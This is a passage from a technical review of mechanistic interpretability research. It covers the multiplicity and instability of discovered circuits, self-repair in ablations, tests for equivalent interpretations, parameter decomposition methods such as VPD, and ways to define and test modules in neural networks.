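For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subgraph as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They listed the ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. They accepted a reading of a circuit if each gate's value always followed from the values assigned to earlier neurons. Circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

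The algorithm-first strategy was tried with only two algorithms. A match required that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always led both to give the same output. There were 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

No network had just one interpreted circuit, and the number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one.

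The circuit criterion was weaker than the tests in the indirect-object study. A circuit only had to reproduce the output, so it could contain unnecessary neurons, and nobody checked what the network did without it. Stricter tests would probably remove many of the 85 circuits. But the algorithm-first strategy already relies on interventions and still left 159 matches. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, so less spare capacity may reduce the number. It is unclear how this applies to language models, which learn far more tasks but are also far larger.

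A researcher can use any of these explanations to predict the network's output, but to learn whether the network computes OR as an intermediate step, they need criteria that rule out the alternatives.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, so researchers repeat a circuit search with something changed and compare the resulting circuits. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

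In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran a gradient-based circuit search 100 times, each time on examples redrawn from the same dataset. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap much further. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under this kind of resampling is at least 0.8.

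Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when single edges in GPT-2 small were patched exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. More data or better estimates could reduce this kind of instability, but they would not help if several circuits meet the criteria equally well.

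Many of the circuits in this study also explained the model poorly. For the indirect-object task in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence about whether circuits that pass a faithfulness test are also unstable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise with a better scoring method. Integrated gradients give every step between two inputs the same weight, even when the activation barely changes in one step and jumps in the next. Their method weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step. The circuits it found on resampled data overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

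The differences between sentence templates remained even with better scoring. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb-agreement task, the circuits from GPT-2 small fell into two groups of templates with almost no overlap. Models trained with sparse weights also used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task by which inputs engage the same circuit, not by what people regard as one task.

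Circuits with different edges can do the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should predict "D". They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture, three times each. The 75 circuits differed in their edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But edges found in only one frequency range also helped on words from the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

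A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same tests detected different computations in these models. The researchers also found that the difference between circuits is easy to miss if a test keeps all outgoing edges of the selected nodes instead of only the selected edges. Keeping all outgoing edges raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

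In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) combined published choices of search method, ablation, metric and other settings to look for circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%, and the circuits' functions agreed only slightly more often than chance. The most common summary placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it mainly in late ones.

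The overlap figure depends partly on circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 1,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge one, their overlap is only 1%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, pairs still disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits.

These results are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the search method and its settings. Mahale also changed the metric and the ablation, which help define what the circuit is supposed to explain. Both studies suggest that a single circuit diagram contains some edges that matter and others that depend on the search. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a way to separate them by counting how often each edge recurs across settings, though the count depends on which settings the researcher includes.

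### Self-repair

Many circuits may pass the same tests because networks have redundant parts. When researchers ablated the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, other heads made up for most of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed some self-repair to the final normalisation and some to a small number of MLP neurons, and concluded that it probably had no single mechanism. A part may therefore have been in use even if ablating it had little effect.

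Backup parts are hard to find by ablating one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name-mover heads are ablated. For the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, this raised the chance that a backup ranks above another head from 60% to 94%.

Several parts of the network can compensate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier text, and the rest of the network compensated by 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this, and the rest came from heads that normally suppress copying and from the final normalisation. Compensation also occurred when the retrieval heads stayed active but had less precise weights, so it is not only a side effect of setting activations to zero.

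*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components mostly keep doing what they were already doing after damage, rather than reacting to it as the word "repair" suggests. The paper studies how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values, which they call doses. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at a neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much another unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

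$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. In an invented example with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the unit's contribution is −1 in the intact model and rises to 1 when the dose is 0. In an ablation study, the unit would appear to have taken over, although it followed the same rule throughout. If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the dose fell.

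Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

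This is good evidence that some apparent backups were already active, but three of those ten heads did not fit this explanation. The four larger models also did only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues had picked units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and ordinary ablations can fall outside this range. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2. The ablation changes the activation more than switching to the false statement would.

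### What persists across training, scale and tasks

If parts of a network can replace one another, the attention heads that do a particular job may change during training. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for identifying indirect objects and continuing sequences through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the results, individual components fluctuated but the algorithm stayed stable.

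Merullo and colleagues (2024) looked for reuse between tasks and found that, in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for indirect objects and a circuit for naming the colour of an object shared about 78% of their attention heads. Makou and colleagues point out that this study compared whole heads and found only one circuit per task. The 78% is hard to interpret without repeated searches, because the circuits from two searches for the same task might not overlap much more than that.

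### Comparing networks without interpreting them

To find out whether two networks use the same algorithm, researchers have usually had to interpret both. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids this. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is within a small fixed distance of some implementation of the other.

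Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva create a sample by changing components outside each network's circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation the same. They then measure how well a linear transformation maps one variant's internal representations onto another's.

Each round has two checks. One is whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of that network as it is to a variant of the second. The other is the same check with the networks swapped. If the networks share an interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time. With $s$ yes answers in $n$ rounds, the score is

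$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Ten rounds give 20 checks. If 11 of the answers are yes, the score is 0.9. If all 20 are yes, the score is 0, because each network's variants are then always closer to one another.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broader similarities between algorithms.

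On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that each family has its own circuit for the task. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could explain the low score between them, and the experiment included no two models from different families that were known to share an algorithm. This is less of a concern given the test with 600 small networks, whose architectures also varied.

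Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of tokens with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation.

The method can be used without an interpretation of the circuit, but someone has to identify a circuit first to decide which components are safe to change. If several circuits pass the usual tests, the choice among them could affect the score.

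### Stable and vague descriptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* generalizes from the work of Tigges, Merullo and their colleagues to suggest that if an algorithm persists while its components change, the better explanation may be at the level of the algorithm. The same could apply to subspaces that reappear across SAE training runs when individual latents do not.

Stability across models supports a level of description, but vague descriptions are also stable. "The model outputs the name that occurs only once" is true of every network that does the indirect-object task, whatever happens inside it. Sun and Toneva measure this vagueness with interpretive compression, the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. It is highest for a description that treats the whole network as a single step from input to output, because every network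 with the right outputs implements that description.

In Mahale's data, coarse descriptions of circuits looked more stable than detailed ones only because there were fewer of them. When he described each circuit just as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, two circuits got different descriptions 57% of the time. With a more detailed set of 12 descriptions, the figure was 77%. If all descriptions were equally common and assigned at random, the figures would be about 67% and 92%. The observed disagreement was therefore 86% of the chance rate for the coarse descriptions and 84% for the detailed ones.

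A stable description is therefore good evidence for a level only if it could have turned out to be false. The description "checks whether each number occurs once" fits all 600 networks that Sun and Toneva built, so it rules out none of them. "Sorts the list first" fits 400 and rules out the 200 that count. It also implies that the network contains a sorted list somewhere, which a researcher can look for and try to change. A description of one particular sorting algorithm fits only 100 networks but gives more detailed predictions about each. The broader description may be better for comparing many networks, but a researcher who wants to edit one network needs to know its particular components, even if no other network has them.

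## Components of the weights as units

Changing what a network does requires changing its weights, and knowing which features the network represents does not show which weights to change. Features describe the results at each stage of the computation, and the weights and nonlinear functions turn one stage into the next. Some researchers have therefore started to divide up the weights instead of the activations.

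Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without computing them in the same way, because the two differ in form. A transcoder is much wider than the MLP it imitates and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can carry out computations that the MLP cannot. Its steps need not correspond to any particular weights in the model, which makes it hard to plan an edit or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. If researchers instead write the weights as a sum of parts, every combination of those parts is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

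Each parameter component assigns a value, often zero, to every weight in the network, and the components add up to the original weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers. They contend that a single parameter component implements this fact. Removing that component should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

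### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest of three related methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It trains a set of components to add up to the network's weights. It also aims to use few components on each input and to keep each one simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each weight matrix. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the top-scoring ones. Training adjusts these components until the output matches the original network's output.

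Braun and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the components add up to the network's weights, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. Such components always reproduce the network's behaviour when all of them are present, but quite different weights could also reproduce it.

The method recovered known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms extended over several layers. But it needed too much memory for real models, because each component is as large as the network itself. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. The researcher also had to guess how many components each input needs, and the method relied on gradients, which can be poor estimates of causal effects.

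In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with subcomponents, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix. They write a matrix $W$ as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with $V_c$, its read direction, and multiplies the result by $U_c$, its write direction. If $V_c$ is (1, 0) and $U_c$ is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) has a dot product of 3 with $V_c$, so the output is (0, 6). A rank-one piece of a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million. The sum can contain more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

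Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Instead of using gradient estimates, the 2025 paper tested whether ablating subcomponents by random amounts changed the output. This worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones where the first method failed.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging ablations. Its subcomponents must add up to the weights. Each should be simple, and only a few should be needed on any input. Any set that includes those few must give nearly the same output as the full model.

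A rank-one subcomponent could still contain two unrelated mechanisms, because if both write in the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix. To favor separating them, VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues use the formula $s \log_2(1+s)$, which gives a penalty of about 25 for one subcomponent needed on eight tokens, but about 19 in total for two subcomponents needed on four tokens each.

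### Why every combination matters

Circuit researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit at once. VPD's third requirement is stricter because it covers every combination of unneeded subcomponents, including partial ablations. Suppose that, on some prompt, component A raises the logit of "Rome" by 3 and component B lowers it by 3:

| What remains of A and B | Change in the logit of "Rome" |
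|---|---|
| All of both | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | +3 |
| Only B | −3 |
| All of A and half of B | +1.5 |

Ablating both components at once has no effect, so the usual test would count both as unneeded. Every other ablation in the table changes the output, so the stricter rule counts both as needed.

Without this rule, a decomposition could pass while describing nothing inside the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a contrived decomposition with one component for each training text, designed to give the right output on that text alone, and a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. If only the matching component is treated as needed on each text, the decomposition reproduces every output perfectly, but it is just a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes it because restoring some of the other components would disrupt the output.

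The rule also discourages feature splitting. If four narrow subcomponents each perform the full computation of one broad mechanism in a different context, restoring the three unneeded ones makes the output about four times as large as it should be.

If a decomposition passes this test, researchers can combine its explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second. Running the network with both sets should still give the right output on each text. Researchers could then build an account of a whole behaviour from explanations of single inputs. Combining explanations is not safe if the components in one might interfere with another.

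### Estimating causal importance

The main observable at this level is a subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1 for each token position. A value of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent by any amount should leave the output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. To test these values, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

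where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g$ is 0.3, the mask can fall anywhere between 0.3 and 1.

There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so a second network predicts $g$ for every subcomponent from the model's activations. Training penalises both high values of $g$ and any change in the output under the masks, so $g$ should stay high only where the model's output depends on the subcomponent.

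*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* draws $r$ at random. Random masks can miss rare combinations that badly damage the output, so VPD also adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model without this step, the same kind of search found masks that made its predictions worse than random.

A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly the input aligns with its read direction, while its causal importance also depends on what the rest of the network does with the result. One subcomponent in the 2026 study activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. It belongs to the query matrix of an attention layer, so it can affect the output only if an earlier position has a matching key.

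### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the embedding and unembedding and divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, a token position needed 205 of them. The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of total training compute at which the original model predicted equally well.

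| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones masked at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed subcomponents alone therefore predict about as well as the full model did an eighth of the way through training. Some of what the model learned later must depend on subcomponents that the method classifies as unneeded.

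The stricter requirement also holds only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, where 0 means identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 when the search for damaging masks ran for 20 steps, 3.84 when it ran for 80, and 40.2 when it ran for 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal.

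How VPD compares with transcoders depends on how the transcoders were trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active units. Ordinary transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD is trained to reproduce the final output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD lost its overall advantage. The best of them increased the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.42 for VPD in the same setting.

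These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on clean inputs increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one's input included errors from the transcoders before it. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting tested. Its subcomponents are parts of the original MLPs, so they have less room to learn a substitute computation that works in only one setting.

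To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had it pick out the odd one. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. As with the description scores of SAE latents, a high score is limited evidence that a unit reflects something the model learned.

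The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

Bushnaq and colleagues also report that 57.0% of latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This comparison is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run, although each run produces a similar number of them. Between runs with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a write direction and its best match was 0.48 for VPD, below the 0.5 that counted as a match, and 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders.

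### Attention computations spread over several heads

VPD can describe attention computations that extend over several heads, because its query and key subcomponents are not confined to one head. For head $h$, the attention score from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$, before scaling and the softmax, is

$$z^h_{ts} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{t-s}\,U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_s)$$

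Here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the normalised residual stream vectors, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. Each term pairs a query subcomponent $c$ with a key subcomponent $c'$. Their read directions are the same for every head, and the middle factor gives the strength of their interaction in a given head at a given distance. Researchers can therefore trace one interaction across all heads in a layer.

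Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second layer, which has six heads. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a previous-token head. The team found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, that interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Ablating the other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect on attention to recent tokens.

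The ablation matters because every subcomponent can have weights in all the heads by default. Weights spread over several heads are therefore only weak evidence of a shared computation. The heads also seem to read different information from the tokens they attend to, although the measurements are close to what random matrices would give.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, newlines and brackets. This makes some heads attend to nearby punctuation and another attend to punctuation much further back. The subcomponent for "to be" and similar verbs works mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The pair of subcomponents that links these verbs to the pronoun "it" sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A head can therefore contain parts of several computations, and some are concentrated in fewer heads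 than others.

### A circuit and an edit

Bushnaq and colleagues described circuits using attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They first looked for the subcomponents needed for this prediction by ablating all the others at once, which gave a circuit of six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries the subject's female gender from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb and raises the probability of pronouns.

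With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. The circuit also predicted "her" for "The lady lost her crown". But the researchers found combinations of the excluded subcomponents that reduced the probability to below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her", but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

Including the search in the selection process gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under damaging ablations. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown". The larger circuit is more robust, but Bushnaq and colleagues traced only its two main paths and did not try to explain the rest. They expect most circuits found without such a search to leave out parts in the same way. If so, a small circuit that passes the usual faithfulness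 test may be a readable summary of only the main paths in the computation.

The researchers also edited the weights by hand, without any training. One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP was important on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

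For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small additions to the same weight matrix, a common method called LoRA. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit, near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, it still had fewer near emoticons but more elsewhere. They say they chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that understanding a piece of the weights can be enough to make a targeted change, but ordinary training did better with enough examples.

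### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may need several directions or several layers, so researchers have to group subcomponents into full parameter components. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses on each token. They define the cost of a grouping as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is needed, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as needed whenever any of its members is. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name one group, while $\alpha$ sets the cost of describing each subcomponent in it.

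Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 1. Two single subcomponents, each needed on 100 tokens, take 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 bits. Merging them lowers the total to 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200 bits if they are always needed together, but raises it to 200 × 12 = 2,400 bits if they never are. Merging reduces the total when more than about 17% of the tokens that need one subcomponent also need the other. If $\alpha$ is 10, this threshold rises to about 67%.

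The algorithm begins with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing among the few merges that give the lowest objective value. It then keeps the grouping reached when further merging stopped lowering the objective. One resulting component contains subcomponents from the value matrices of two attention layers, and these subcomponents are all important mainly on left angle brackets.

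The groups depend on $\alpha$. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis. The method also considers only subcomponents needed at the same token position, so it could fail to group the query and key parts of an induction head, which work at different positions.

### Scale, cost and the existence of mechanisms

The 2026 results come from one small model, and the compute the method needs could limit its use on larger ones. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, and each step ran the model several times to find damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of texts, which might take much less compute but would miss mechanisms that the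 model does not use on those texts.

The decomposition may not be equally good in every layer. The second layer has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the others. Its MLP subcomponents also interact unusually often, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer is partly faulty. Their detailed attention examples come from the same layer, so those examples need checking in other layers and models.

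Dividing up the weights also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Subcomponents can combine in complicated ways at the MLP's nonlinear function, and attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affects another but not the rule that connects them. Preliminary measurements suggest that many pairs hardly interact, but don't show how much the remaining interactions affect the output.

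It is also unclear how strictly to apply the requirement about combinations. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add small amounts of interference that normally cancel out. Suppose 50 mechanisms each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 subtract 0.1. Ablating all 100 changes nothing, but ablating only the 50 that subtract raises the logit by 5. Under the strict rule, all 100 would count as needed, although the model barely uses them. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same masks on many texts at once so that it would find systematic faults instead of chance combinations. Causal importance depends on such choices, much as SAE latents depend on dictionary size.

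It is also uncertain whether large networks contain a fixed set of mechanisms. Researchers could check the method against known mechanisms in the toy networks, but not in the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many different sets of components might describe the language model equally well. That could explain why different seeds give different subcomponents, but so could poor optimisation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether decompositions from different seeds pass the same ablation tests and predict the same effects of an edit.

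## Modules: competing definitions and how to test them

Researchers look for a circuit by starting with one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and a different behaviour leads to a different circuit. Calling part of a network a module is a broader claim that the part has its own job, does that job on many inputs, and depends only weakly on the other parts. A circuit could run through several modules and share them with many other circuits. If a network has modules, researchers can study them one at a time and then combine what they learn.

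Researchers use several definitions of a module, each with its own observable:

| Basis of the definition | What counts as a module | Main observable |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Neurons with strong connections to one another and weak ones to the rest | Share of connection strength that leaves the group |
| Task masks | The weights that a task needs | Performance with only those weights, and without them |
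| Joint activity | Neurons that are active on the same inputs | Average activation on those inputs |
| Shared use | Neurons that matter for related tasks but not for others | Overlap between tasks, and damage from ablation |
| Separable subspace | Directions whose removal impairs one function and spares another | Double dissociation index |

Grouping weight subcomponents by description length would give yet another definition.

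Neuroscientists have a stricter standard, double dissociation, which researchers can apply to a module under any of these definitions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) describe it as the gold standard for modularity in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Either result alone is weaker evidence. If removing part of a network ruins long division but not counting, division may simply be easier to disrupt. Finding a second part whose removal ruins counting but not division rules out that explanation.

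### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. They divide the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and compute the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

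Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge strengths at every neuron in the group, so edges inside the group count twice. Each fraction is the share of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups, and a low total means the network divides easily into clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had used the same score.

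Take a network with three layers of two neurons each: A1 and B1, A2 and B2, A3 and B3. Between adjacent layers, neurons with the same letter are connected with strength 4, and neurons with different letters with strength 1. If the A neurons form one group and the B neurons the other, four edges of strength 1 run between the groups. Each group has a volume of 20, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Grouping A1, A2 and B3 against the other three neurons cuts edges of total strength 10, so the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.

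Checking every possible grouping is impractical in a large network, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. This method computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph and uses them to assign $k$ coordinates to each neuron. Strongly connected neurons tend to end up close together, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons.

A few large weights can lower the n-cut even if their arrangement is random. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In the six-neuron example, a shuffle might give A1 both strong connections in the first layer and B1 both weak ones. The best division into two groups then has an n-cut of about 0.72, so the original network's n-cut of 0.4 depends on how its weights are arranged.

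Their experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards. With 12 groups, the n-cut can be at most 12, and their multi-layer perceptrons started training at 10.2 to 10.4. Training lowered the n-cut in most cases. Whether the networks were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies depended on how they had been trained, and dropout made this more likely in the perceptrons. Six larger published classifiers were each more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

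Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they made images of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were always the same. In the other, the right answer was the last digit of their sum, so the network had to process both halves and could do so separately. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower, so the experiment only partly supports the hypothesis.

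The n-cut also depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but changes the edge strengths. The measure is also harder to apply to a transformer, because the residual stream lets every component affect all later ones. A graph with edges only between adjacent layers would omit most of these connections.

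### Whether the clusters have functions

The n-cut uses no inputs or activations, so it gives no information about what a cluster does. To study what clusters do, Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) built graphs from either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activations, clustered each graph, and split each cluster by layer. They then compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

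They measured the importance and coherence of groups of neurons. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same feature of the input. More of the clusters were highly important than chance would produce, but the clusters were not always more important than random groups on average. This can happen when a few clusters matter a great deal and most are ordinary. The clusters were also reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class of the image. So the networks showed no clear sign of having, for example, one cluster for dogs and another for cars.

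These results suggest that wiring contains some information about function. They do not show a double dissociation, because a cluster can be important when every class depends on it. To show that two clusters have different functions, researchers would have to remove each one and find that different abilities suffer.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) identify modules by task instead of by wiring. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They train the mask to preserve good performance on one task while removing weights that the task does not need. The remaining weights are the candidate module.

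Suppose the network can add and multiply. The researcher first checks that the weights kept for addition are enough to add. She then inverts the mask, so that only the other weights remain. If the removed weights are needed for addition and nothing else, the network should still multiply but no longer add. Getting the reverse result with a mask for multiplication would complete a double dissociation.

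The inverted mask is more informative than the original mask. Choosing among many weights is a kind of training, so the search could assemble a subnetwork that adds in a way the full network does not. The result is harder to dismiss when inverting the mask removes one ability and leaves the other intact.

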